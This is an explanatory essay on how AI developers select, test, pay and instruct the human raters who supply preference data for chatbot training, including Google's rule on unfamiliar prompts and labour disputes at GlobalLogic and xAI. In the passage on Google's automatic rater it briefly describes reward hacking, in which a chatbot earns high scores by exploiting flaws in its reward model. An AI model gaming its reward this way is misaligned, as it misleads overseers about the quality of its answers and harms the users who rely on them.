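Meta first focused on written examples, which it bought from vendors. Touvron and colleagues noticed that the choice of vendor or platform could make a marked difference to the resulting model. They then compared 180 of the written examples with the model's own responses and found that the model's were often about as good. They stopped at 27,540 examples and shifted their effort to collecting comparisons. They describe the people who made these comparisons only as "human annotators" and don't say who employed them.

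The two projects differed in several other ways:

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, by Meta's count | 166,353 | 1,418,091 |
| Raters | About 30 select workers and a larger general group | Number not published |
| When selection took place | After workers had produced data | Before candidates joined |
| Agreement with the developer's staff | About 63%, which the researchers measured afterwards | At least 27 of 31 questions, as a condition of entry |
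| Comparisons with only a faint preference | Left out | Kept |

Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 63.2% of the choices in Meta's own helpfulness data and 72.0% in Anthropic's. Testing raters may still make their choices more consistent, and so easier to predict. Meta's lower figure is not evidence against this, because the responses differed and Anthropic had left out its weakest preferences. The model predicted the choices of Meta's raters 80.7% of the time when they called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, barely above guessing, when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. How similar the two responses are seems to affect these figures more than how the developer chose the rater.

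Meta also let a rater's confidence affect training. Anthropic gave equal weight to every comparison it kept, but Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores, and made it larger when the rater had expressed a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

This made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially where the two responses clearly differed, but it also gives a confident mistake more influence. In the lisinopril example, which had no margin, choosing the wrong dose gave a loss of 0.97 and moved each score by 0.62. A rater who likes the wrong answer's headings and advice about salt may well call it significantly better. If m is then, say, 1, the loss is 1.70 and each score moves by 0.82.

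To evaluate finished models, Meta had three people judge each item and used Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance as kappa does, to measure how much they agreed. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2 chatbot and ChatGPT.

Agreement on safety averaged a much higher 0.92 for Llama 2's responses, but few of those responses broke the rules, and raters who marked every response as safe would agree completely. Agreement was lower for models such as Vicuna, which broke the rules more often.

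### Why neither company required subject knowledge

In both projects the raters wrote the prompts. InstructGPT's raters mostly had to judge whatever OpenAI's customers had asked, but Anthropic's and Meta's could keep to topics they understood, so neither company had to match prompts to raters who knew the subject. Raters may still be unable to judge the answers to their own prompts, because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. A rater who asks what dose of lisinopril to take, for example, probably doesn't know. If raters do keep to familiar topics, the reward model is trained on few specialist questions, just as it is when raters skip them.

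Bai and colleagues chose a task that was as intuitive and familiar as possible. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. For example, people can judge whether a reply to someone in a difficult personal situation shows enough empathy, and they don't need a degree to do it. About seven in ten of the 28 select workers who answered a survey had a degree anyway, but the published results don't include their fields of study.

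Touvron and colleagues argue that raters can usefully compare answers better than any they could write, much as people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. The argument is convincing for style and tone, but not for a drug dose, which a rater has to know or look up.

Meta instructed annotators to write truthful responses, but its criteria for reviewing those responses did not include accuracy. Content managers approved a response if it fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, had no language errors and avoided the harmful categories. Meta's main comparison with other chatbots used about 4,000 prompts, none of them on coding or reasoning, so its raters rarely needed technical knowledge.

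Raters could even fault a medical answer without knowing any medicine. Llama 2 broke Meta's safety rules relatively often when it gave unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Anyone can check for a disclaimer, but an answer that included one and gave the wrong dose of lisinopril could easily pass.

Meta did recruit specialists to help find the model's faults. More than 350 people, including experts in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, tried to make the model misbehave, and Meta used data from their attempts in training. They probed risks including unqualified health advice, but the paper doesn't list medicine among their fields. So Meta saw the value of domain qualifications for finding faults, but didn't require any in its four tests for annotators.

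### What later documents disclose about raters

Anthropic soon moved part of the judging from people to a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness, so crowdworkers still made the comparisons in which a wrong dose would be most likely to come up.

Bai and colleagues reported the platforms they used, the approximate size of the select group, the agreement rate and a standard of paying significantly above California's minimum wage. Anthropic now covers crowd workers briefly in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The coverage is about a page at most in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than a page in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

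The most specific account of what a recent card says about pay is ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms. According to its summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's contracts with data work platforms require fair and ethical pay and safe working practices wherever the workers live. A language model wrote the summary and nobody checked it, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Anthropic has extended its standard to workers in every country, but "fair" is harder for an outsider to verify than a margin above a known minimum wage. The duty also falls on the platforms, so a worker's actual pay depends on how well Anthropic enforces its contracts.

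The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, quotes the card for Claude 4, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its data sources, alongside public web pages and data from users who had agreed to share it. The quoted passage does not name the services or distinguish people who rate responses from people who write them. The report still gives Anthropic a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data, so a developer can earn that score without naming its vendors.

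In a summary it published for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI lists "human-generated text" among the training data for GPT-6 Astra. The phrase could refer to contractors' work or to ordinary web pages. Like the statements about Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the summary doesn't give the number of raters, their qualifications or their agreement rate.

Meta has disclosed less since Llama 2. *Decoding Alignment* found no information on the number or demographics of Llama 2's annotators, and nothing in Meta's later work about how annotators were hired or selected. The model card for Llama 4, released in 2025, mentions that Meta uses classifiers built on language models to help select high-quality prompts and responses.

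## Google's rule that Gemini raters may not skip unfamiliar subjects

Raters for Google's chatbot, which launched as Bard and is now called Gemini, have to judge whatever their employer assigns. Those at the vendor GlobalLogic could at first skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but in December 2024 they learned that they no longer could. Anthropic's and Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, so they could keep to subjects they knew.

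### The Bard raters' complaints in 2023

Six contract workers told Alba that their tasks had grown in number and complexity as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI. Raters at the vendors Appen and Accenture earned as little as $14 an hour and described minimal training. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, the Appen rater who said that an AI system flagged slow workers, wrote to Congress that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The next month Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise, and got their jobs back later that month.

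Tight deadlines do more harm when raters don't know the subject, because they need time to look things up. Google's instructions offered some help. One task described in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* gave raters a user's question, the model's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add to it. Someone with no medical training can check a dose by seeing whether the source gives the same figure, but that figure may refer to something else. Some patients take 40 milligrams of lisinopril as a maintenance dose, so a source could easily mention it, and the rater would have to notice that the user had asked about the starting dose.

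Alba reports that raters who were unsure could reach Google only through a comments box on each task, and that raters did not know where the responses came from or where their feedback went. OpenAI's raters in 2020, by contrast, could ask the researchers questions in a chat room.

Google responded that some of the worried workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy. That is plausible for some tasks, and raters can spot many faults without expertise. For example, when asked for words made from seven letters, the model listed "wagon" and then repeated "WOKE" 42 times. But the guidelines also told raters to make sure responses contained no inaccurate information, so if Google wanted them to judge only tone, it needed to tell them.

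### GlobalLogic's generalists and super raters

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, had for years supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, and in 2023 it began hiring "super raters" for Google's AI products. One of the first 25 was Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that he often graded and rewrote AI responses, or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing agencies to find more.

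Super raters reportedly needed a master's degree or a doctorate, but accounts differ on how strict the requirement was. Fraizer writes that they "usually" have one, and PhoneArena reports that many do. Goreja (2025), summarising a WIRED investigation in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, describes writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees in particular fields. GlobalLogic probably made exceptions. None of these accounts mentions a test of subject knowledge.

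The degree made a clearer difference to pay than to the work. Fraizer says that both groups did the same kind of work. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* includes a survey run by raters, in which super raters averaged $21.85 an hour and generalists $17.47, a premium of 25%. Some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32, so many later hires earned much less under the same title. Another complaint in the letter is that raters were turning down editor and reviewer roles because the extra responsibility brought little or no extra money. That could affect quality, since a reviewer may be the only other person who looks at a rating.

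An advanced degree is of some use outside its field. Somebody with a doctorate in history has learned to read closely and distrust weak sources, and would probably research an unfamiliar question better than most people. Recruits working on Google's chatbot told The Christian Science Monitor that they could tell a story, teach a petulant pupil and source knowledge. These skills are useful for judging a chatbot, but they don't give a historian medical knowledge, such as the right starting dose of lisinopril.

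If a vendor's raters hold advanced degrees spread evenly across 20 fields and it assigns prompts at random, a question about drugs reaches a pharmacologist only 5% of the time. To do better, the vendor has to match prompts to raters' fields. GlobalLogic advertises "domain raters" for evaluating model output on its page *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*, but the page doesn't name Google, so it is poor evidence of how the company staffed Gemini. If GlobalLogic had matched Gemini prompts to raters well, the raters would seldom have needed a rule about unfamiliar subjects.

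### The old wording and the new

The news site TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the main passages:

| | Earlier guideline | Guideline of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar subject | Skip the task if you lack "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |
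| What to do instead | Nothing further | "Rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that you lack knowledge of the area |
| Grounds for skipping that remain | | Much of the information is missing, or the content is harmful and requires special consent forms |

One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style, format and other factors, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) attributes the statement to spokesperson Shira McNamara and largely accepts it, although it says the change feels like lowering standards to process more data.

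There is little reason to doubt the reported wording, because a Google spokesperson defended it to Engadget, arguing that it need not make Gemini less accurate since raters would rate only what they understood. Google's reason for the change is much less clear. Android Authority's guess about volume is plausible, but Google may also have wanted feedback it had been missing on specialist questions.

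### Passed to someone better, or lost?

The contractor assumed that a skipped prompt went to a more suitable rater. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority reports whether it went to a specialist, back into the general pool, or to no one.

Take the case where it went back into the pool and kept moving until somebody rated it. Let p be the share of raters who know the subject, all of whom rate the prompt when they see it. Let u be the share of the other raters who rate it anyway, perhaps because they don't realise what they don't know. The chance that the final rating comes from somebody who knows the subject is:

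p / (p + (1 − p)u)

With p at 5%, as in the example of 20 fields, the result depends almost entirely on u:

| Raters without the knowledge who rate the prompt anyway | Chance that the rating comes from someone with the knowledge |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| One in ten | 34% |
| None | 100% |

The same percentages would apply if Google dropped every skipped prompt, because the formula also gives the share of knowledgeable raters among those who did not skip. The contractor was therefore right that skipping improves accuracy, whether or not a more knowledgeable rater later saw the prompt. But if one in ten of the unqualified raters goes ahead, dropping skipped prompts leaves Google with ratings for only about 15% of such prompts, and it learns very little about how Gemini handles the rest.

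As with OpenAI's similar rule for InstructGPT, the old guideline's effect depended largely on whether raters noticed that a question was too hard for them. Its examples were coding and maths, where raters probably do usually notice. They are probably much more likely to miss it with the lisinopril question, so for medicine the old rule was worth having but probably protected the data less than the contractor hoped.

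### What the note is worth

If every rater who would have skipped a prompt under the old rule now writes a note instead, Google can set aside those raters' judgements of accuracy and keep their judgements of style. It would then have the same information about accuracy as before and more about everything else. This is the best case for the change, and it depends on Google reading the notes and acting on them.

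Google could do this by sending the noted prompts to specialists, excluding them from measurements of accuracy, or giving them less weight in training. To reduce the weight, a developer multiplies the loss for that pair by a number between 0 and 1. When the rater in the earlier lisinopril example picked the wrong dose, the mistake moved each response's score by 0.62. A weight of 0.1 would cut this to about 0.06, and a weight of 0 would have the same effect on the reward model as a skip. But if nobody uses the notes, a guess counts as much as a pharmacologist's judgement, and the chance of a knowledgeable rating falls back to 5%.

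Google has not said what it does with the raters' notes. Free-text notes are harder to process than checkboxes, though a language model could sort most of them fairly easily. In 2023, the comments box was the Bard raters' only link to Google, and they did not know whether anyone acted on what they wrote.

Raters may not write the notes reliably either. Admitting ignorance takes time and may look bad to whoever reviews their performance. Fraizer reports that in 2025 GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate and forbade them to ask one another too many questions. If a similar target applies to people who rate responses, some will not admit what they don't know. Others may add the note to everything to protect themselves, and it would then no longer show which subjects they don't know.

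The instruction to rate "the parts of the prompt you understand" suits a response that mixes code with explanation, because a rater can judge the explanation and ignore the code. It is harder to apply to the lisinopril pair, because the rater understands every word of both answers and so has no part to leave out.

### One score for style and accuracy

Google's point about style is strongest if raters score style separately. Suppose the form has separate fields for layout and accuracy, and lets raters mark accuracy "cannot judge". The rater could give Response A 3 for layout and Response B 5, and a doctor could fill in the accuracy scores later. If there is only one overall score, the rater might give A 4 and B 5, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the headings and how much from a belief that B was right.

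Under the 2023 guidelines, raters were to judge helpfulness from several qualities together, including specificity, freshness and coherence, according to Alba. Google said it used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback, but a finer scale doesn't separate the qualities that go into the score. The reports on the 2024 guidance don't describe the rating form, so raters may have been scoring the qualities separately by then.

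Google also relied on aggregation, and the case for it is better than it may sound. Imagine two versions of Gemini that differ only in that the newer one gets 50 out of 1,000 specialist questions wrong that the older one got right. Raters who all knew the subjects would prefer the newer version in 47.5% of comparisons. If only 5% of raters know the subject of each question and the rest choose at random, the figure is about 49.9%. The drop is still there, but it is 20 times smaller, and to distinguish it from chance Google would need about 640,000 comparisons, against 1,600 with knowledgeable raters. (These numbers put the drop at two standard errors.)

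Even that assumes the other raters choose at random. If they share a preference for wrong answers that look thorough, the newer version could win no matter how many ratings Google collects.

Google pointed Engadget to another check, a benchmark called FACTS Grounding that it had released that week. The benchmark tests whether a response accurately reflects the material supplied with the prompt. It would show whether Gemini can correctly report a dose from a leaflet the user has pasted in. It doesn't test answers to users who ask about lisinopril without supplying a leaflet, because those answers depend on what the model has learned or can find.

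### Whether the ratings train Gemini

Google's statement that ratings have no direct effect on its algorithms is hard to reconcile with its description of how Gemini learns. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes RLHF as part of Gemini's training and says that evaluators' feedback on the quality of responses "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". The technical report for *Gemma* (2024), a family of open models from Google, describes training a reward function on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, "similarly to Gemini".

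Both statements can be true. If the ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot, Google may regard their effect as indirect, although the wrong choice about lisinopril would still affect the chatbot. Alternatively, GlobalLogic's ratings may only measure Gemini, while other people supply the preference pairs. *Gemma* reports that Google used human raters both to supply preference pairs and to compare the finished models with a competitor's. Ratings used only for measurement can still influence a model if Google uses the results to decide which version to release.

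GlobalLogic's raters seem to have done at least some work for model training. In its February 2025 complaint to the labour board, the union described a group of about 1,800 people doing "rating, labeling and training" for Google (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Levario and others rewrote responses, and a developer can use a rewritten response as an example for the model to imitate. Google's denial covers only ratings, not these rewrites.

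Google says that experts typically write or review the examples its models learn to imitate, but it does not say that the people who compare responses are typically experts. It says that preference data may include incorrect responses so that models learn to recognise and avoid them, which works only if the rater prefers the correct response.

### What Google has not published

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google scores of 0 for disclosing its sources of new human-generated data, its instructions to workers and its labour practices. The company said that details about training data could help people who want to manipulate it. That is a fair reason not to name a vendor, since someone could take a job there to corrupt the ratings, but a weaker reason not to say whether specialists see the prompts that ordinary raters can't judge.

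In place of those details, Google cited guidelines it helped develop with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. They advise developers to identify appropriate workers for each task and to set up clear, regular communication with them. If GlobalLogic's raters have no better contact with Google than the Bard raters did, it is hard to see how Google is meeting the second recommendation. On the first, *Decoding Alignment* found only broad statements in Google's Gemini papers and nothing on how the company trains or screens its data labellers. It also found no figures for how much preference data Google collects and no description of any filtering.

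It is unclear whether the December 2024 rule still applies. The 2025 accounts of GlobalLogic by Eidelson, Fraizer and Goreja deal mostly with pay, dismissals and labour complaints, and none mentions skipping. Google could have changed the rule, or begun matching prompts to raters, without either change becoming public.

### The reported automatic rater

Some raters believed they were training their own replacement. According to Goreja, WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a Google AI system that could take over their work. Outlook Business presents this as an allegation. Both accounts are second-hand, and Google's reply in Goreja's article addresses only who employed the raters. The documents may show that somebody was building such a system, but not that it worked or replaced anyone.

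Google had used a model as a rater before. *Gemma* describes using a large model to compare responses automatically, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Google has also said that Gemini 2.5 Pro learned from "human and critic feedback", as Stanford CRFM records. A critic in this sense is usually another model, though Google's answer doesn't explain the term.

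Google's handling of the raters' notes would matter more if an automatic rater learned from GlobalLogic's ratings. Without the notes, the system could not distinguish informed judgements from guesses and, like a reward model, could repeat the raters' mistakes on responses that nobody reads. If Google kept the notes, the system could learn which prompts people tend not to understand and send those to a specialist.

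A model can also help raters without replacing them. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an assistant that uses a search tool to check a response's facts and writes a report for the rater. The researchers compare how accurately people judge responses with and without the assistant, using raters who are weaker fact-checkers than it is. For the lisinopril pair, such a report could supply the starting dose and a source within a three-minute deadline. But if the assistant got the dose wrong, a rater with no medical knowledge would have to open the source to catch the error.

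## xAI's employed tutors and the difference between staff and vendors

GlobalLogic's raters work on Google's chatbot, but Google doesn't employ them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hired many of the raters for its chatbot Grok as employees and called them tutors. Its competitors mostly rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Perfil's June 2026 article *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. A developer that employs its raters can test and train them itself and answer their questions, but it isn't required to do any of this well.

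### How xAI hired tutors and what they did

xAI recruited both generalists and specialists. In an undated advert for generalists, xAI's *AI Tutor (Full-Time)*, it wanted people who read and wrote English well and could find information online. Experience in journalism or technical writing was an advantage, as was a second language, but a degree wasn't necessary. The job was remote and temporary, at $35 to $65 an hour. It would last about six months, and the first two weeks were training.

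xAI required its specialist tutors to have a degree. Its *Medicine Tutor* posting offered $40 to $80 an hour to doctors, nurse practitioners, pharmacists, dentists and anyone with a master's degree or doctorate in a related field. Its *Physics Tutor* posting (2025) offered $45 to $100 an hour to people with a master's degree or doctorate in physics or a closely related field. The medical criteria were much broader than those of Prolific, which accepted only licensed doctors with recent clinical experience. Under xAI's criteria, a dentist who never prescribes lisinopril could qualify alongside a nurse practitioner who prescribes it every week.

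The breadth matters less than it seems, because xAI told medicine tutors to choose problems that matched their own expertise. A pharmacist would have more reason than a dentist to pick the lisinopril question. Anthropic's and Meta's generalists also chose their own subjects, but they could easily have left out hard medical questions. If xAI hires enough people from different branches of medicine, it can get those questions and have people able to judge the answers.

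Khaleda Khan, a journalist in Canada, described a generalist's work in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Her brother had sent her the job posting, and the person who hired her had also been a reporter. She corrected transcripts of speech in various accents, helped train Grok in Hindi and Urdu, looked for errors in AI-generated videos and marked unnatural phrasing. She also traced how Grok had arrived at its answers and corrected invented facts, especially about politics, crime and breaking news.

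Khan's background as a reporter arguably made her a specialist in checking news, whatever her title. Her Urdu work also required knowledge of the language, which a doctorate in physics does not provide.

### The cut of September 2025

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI told its generalist tutors by email that it was reducing their number, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. At least 500 people lost their jobs, leaving about 1,000 of the team's 1,500 members, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports. Those laid off lost access to xAI's systems immediately, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or 30 November at the latest.

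These accounts all rely on Business Insider, which had seen the internal messages, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. But xAI had a chance to deny the story and didn't. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reports that the company instead pointed to a post about hiring more specialists.

Just before the cut, tutors had to take skills tests that would supposedly determine their future roles, according to The Decoder. This was unusual, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not tested their raters' subject knowledge. In principle, testing is better than relying on degrees, because a question about starting doses would show directly whether a tutor could judge the lisinopril pair.

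The way xAI used the tests is less convincing. Tutors had to complete them overnight, and Entrepreneur reports that a little over 200 did. If the final total was close to that, most of the 1,000 or so tutors who stayed must have kept their jobs for some other reason, such as a degree or the team they were already on. A test taken at home overnight also measures how well people look things up, which is a useful skill for a rater but different from noticing, unprompted, that a fluent answer contains the wrong dose.

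### The specialist team since then

The day after the emails, xAI announced that it would "immediately surge" its specialist team tenfold. Perfil reports that in early 2026 it recruited accountants, scientists, finance experts, comedians, and bankers who could make Grok more attractive to Wall Street. The hiring of comedians to judge jokes suggests that xAI had come to consider humour a specialism too.

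The expansion ran into problems. xAI dismissed more tutors in early March. Jack Schwaiger, who ran the training teams for medicine, law and science, left in April, and the head of the finance team also left. By June xAI had paused specialist hiring, at least partly because its human resources department was overloaded and often couldn't process candidates. Perfil's anonymous sources called the pause temporary.

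On 8 June an internal note announced that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite business Starlink, would replace Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer, as head of the tutors. xAI had merged with SpaceX earlier in the year. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes the team then as "hundreds of experts".

xAI did not say how many specialists it started with, so nobody outside can check the tenfold claim exactly. But if the whole team had fewer than 1,000 members in June 2026, the specialists can have multiplied by ten only if there were fewer than 100 of them in September 2025. That seems low for a team that had just kept about 1,000 people in a cut aimed at generalists. Most likely xAI never got close to ten times as many specialists, or else it lost many of them again in March.

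### Employees, vendors' employees and freelancers

Raters can be employees of the developer, like xAI's tutors, or of a vendor such as GlobalLogic. Freelancers on platforms such as Outlier usually have no employer. US law treats them as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or insurance for injuries at work.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, has figures for vendors' employees and freelancers. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. Some respondents also did other work, such as content moderation, and only about 30 were freelancers. The differences between employees and freelancers are therefore rough, but more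 informative than the percentages themselves.

| | Employee of the developer | Employee of a vendor | Freelancer on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | The developer | Usually the vendor; Telus, for example, scores raters on test tasks every week | The platform, often without pay, or the developer, as with InstructGPT |
| Who trains the rater | The developer; two weeks for xAI's full-time generalists | The vendor; 10% of full-time employees were not paid for training | The platform; 56% of freelancers were not paid for training |
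| Hourly pay | $35 to $100 in xAI's adverts | Median of $21.00 full-time and $14.60 part-time | Median of $20.50 |
| Job security | About six months for xAI's generalists | Depends on the vendor's contract with the developer | The platform can suspend an account, usually without pay |
| Confidentiality | xAI bars tutors from working for competitors at the same time | Non-disclosure agreements are common | Non-disclosure agreements are common, but many people use several platforms |

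The hourly rates make freelancing look better than it is. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A freelancer with 29 paid hours at $20.50 who waits another eight hours without pay earns about $16 an hour. xAI's adverts start at $35 an hour, although they give ranges, not what tutors received. xAI's *Medicine Tutor* (2026) also lists health insurance, a pension plan and paid sick leave for eligible jobs in the United States.

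How raters are paid affects their ratings. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task with an estimated time of five minutes paid for five minutes, even if it took ten. At $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on such a task checking the dose of lisinopril effectively earns $7 an hour, while one who guesses in five minutes earns the full $14. More than half of the respondents with such time estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A rater who is paid for every hour worked loses nothing by looking up the dose, unless a manager objects to the pace.

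Raters also do better work if they know what a task is for and can ask about it. In its adverts, xAI promises close work with its technical staff, including on the design of the rating software. Adverts are weak evidence of what happens after hiring, but Khan did at least know which product she was improving and that xAI wanted it to check sources carefully. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, did not know what the company's performance metrics were for, and nobody would give a clear answer. One Outlier freelancer lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the rules and got only what looked like an automated reply. A manager eventually restored the account, which made the freelancer suspect that there had never been a real reason for the suspension.

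Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, said that writers on Google projects spent about a quarter of their day on complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its own AI tool had introduced the errors, so the writers had to search old versions of the text, and they had to correct the errors either way. xAI has no outside firm to blame, which should make a bad instruction easier to trace, but a tutor on a six-month contract may hesitate to tell xAI that its instructions are wrong.

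On platforms, a reviewer who doesn't know the subject can mark down the work of someone who does. This happened to a former Outlier freelancer with expertise in business. Managers preferred not to deal with appeals and recommended doing more tasks to raise the average. In the lisinopril example, a pharmacist could correctly choose 10 milligrams, be marked down by a reviewer who preferred the longer answer, and then have to answer a run of easy questions to raise their average.

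Vendors' employees can also be hired for expertise that their work rarely uses. One respondent with a doctorate said that the employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, but that they did the same work as people without advanced degrees on all but one task. Such a vendor could truthfully tell a developer that it employed biologists, even if other people handled most of the biology questions.

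### The dispute at GlobalLogic

Many of GlobalLogic's raters for Google worked for separate staffing firms. There were at least seven such firms, including Digitive, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A Digitive rater got no holiday pay or sick leave, although GlobalLogic's own employees got some benefits. Super raters who came later through other firms earned $18 to $22 an hour, well below what GlobalLogic had paid its first direct hires, Outlook Business reports.

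In early 2025 Ricardo Levario, by then a task lead among the super raters, sent colleagues a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic responded with a policy that banned talk of wages in its internal online forums but still allowed other subjects unrelated to work, according to the complaint the Alphabet Workers Union filed with the National Labor Relations Board on 18 February. GlobalLogic dismissed Levario the same month for breaking the policy. US law protects employees' right to discuss their pay, whether or not they have a union.

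An audio recording described by Eidelson supports the union's claim that managers discouraged talk about pay, and is better evidence than most such complaints have. In it, a manager encouraged employees to "share memes" but called money and benefits "more of a one-on-one thing". The recording doesn't settle why Levario lost his job. Even if the board rules for the union, it can only order GlobalLogic to change its policy or to reinstate him with back pay. It cannot impose punitive damages.

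That summer, more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) dates the dismissals to August, while Outlook Business reports that they happened over two months. Workers saw the dismissals as part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, and also accused GlobalLogic of replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones.

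The charge of retaliation is harder to support here than in Levario's case. The union had about 60 members at GlobalLogic in early 2024, so unless it had grown a lot, most of the people who lost their jobs weren't members. The pay gap between direct and subcontracted raters would also have given GlobalLogic a financial motive. Whatever the motive, replacing experienced raters removes people who have learned the guidelines and know what kinds of mistakes Gemini makes.

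The dispute also fits with other accounts of pressure on GlobalLogic's raters. A worker in Texas said that raters had almost no training but had to reach 97% accuracy with documents that didn't cover the range of responses they saw. Fraizer had reported the same target for content moderators, so it seems to have applied to raters too. Such a target makes raters less likely to admit when they don't understand a prompt, which Google's December 2024 rule requires them to do. According to a Digitive worker, the head of rating projects for Google warned staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had yet to secure the project.

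### Who counts as the employer in law

When the union complained in February 2025, a Google spokesperson told Eidelson that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", Google's parent company. Google said that Hitachi, as GlobalLogic's owner, was responsible for their working conditions. It added that it expected suppliers to treat workers fairly and audited whether they followed its code of conduct.

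Two companies can legally employ the same person if both have enough control over the work, an arrangement known as joint employment. The labour board had already ruled in two cases that Alphabet jointly employed contract workers, one group on Google Help and the other on YouTube Music. Both groups had voted to join the union, and the board found that Alphabet controlled them closely enough to have a duty to negotiate. Alphabet refused and was still contesting the question in federal court in February 2025. In January 2025, President Trump had dismissed two of the agency's top officials, both Biden appointees, and criticised their views on joint-employer liability.

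Those rulings didn't cover GlobalLogic's raters, but they suggest that developers have a legal incentive to limit contact with a vendor's raters, which probably leads to worse ratings. If control makes a company an employer, a developer that trains those raters, answers their questions and corrects their work gives them better evidence for a claim against it. There is no evidence that Google's lawyers designed its comments box with this in mind, but a company that wanted to avoid becoming a joint employer would have reason to prefer a comments box to a chat room.

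The usual legal question for freelancers is misclassification, meaning whether a platform has labelled an employee as an independent contractor. The answer can decide whether low pay is illegal. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 73% of the 22 respondents who had worked out their real hourly pay, including waiting time, believed it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage. An employee in that position could claim the difference, but a freelancer would first have to show that the platform had misclassified them.

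### Scale AI and its competing customers

Even if its raters are good, a vendor can pose a confidentiality risk when a client's competitor buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google and OpenAI, which both compete with Meta, were also customers of Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) describes concern that Meta could learn about its rivals' development work.

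Developers might reasonably worry, because a vendor may handle a developer's rating instructions, prompts its model handles poorly and responses from models it hasn't released. Even the size of an order could reveal a developer's plans. A sudden request for thousands of comparisons by cardiologists, for example, probably means the developer is trying to improve its model's medical answers.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google planned to leave Scale. OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving too, but said it had started reducing its work with Scale before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. That explanation is convenient because it avoids accusing anyone of spying, and only a week earlier OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that the company would keep working with Scale. But Forbes had also reported that the withdrawal had been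 under way for months. The conflict of interest created by Meta's investment explains Google's departure fairly well, but OpenAI seems to have left at least partly because it wanted raters with more expertise.

Scale had been recruiting better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI still turned increasingly to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts.

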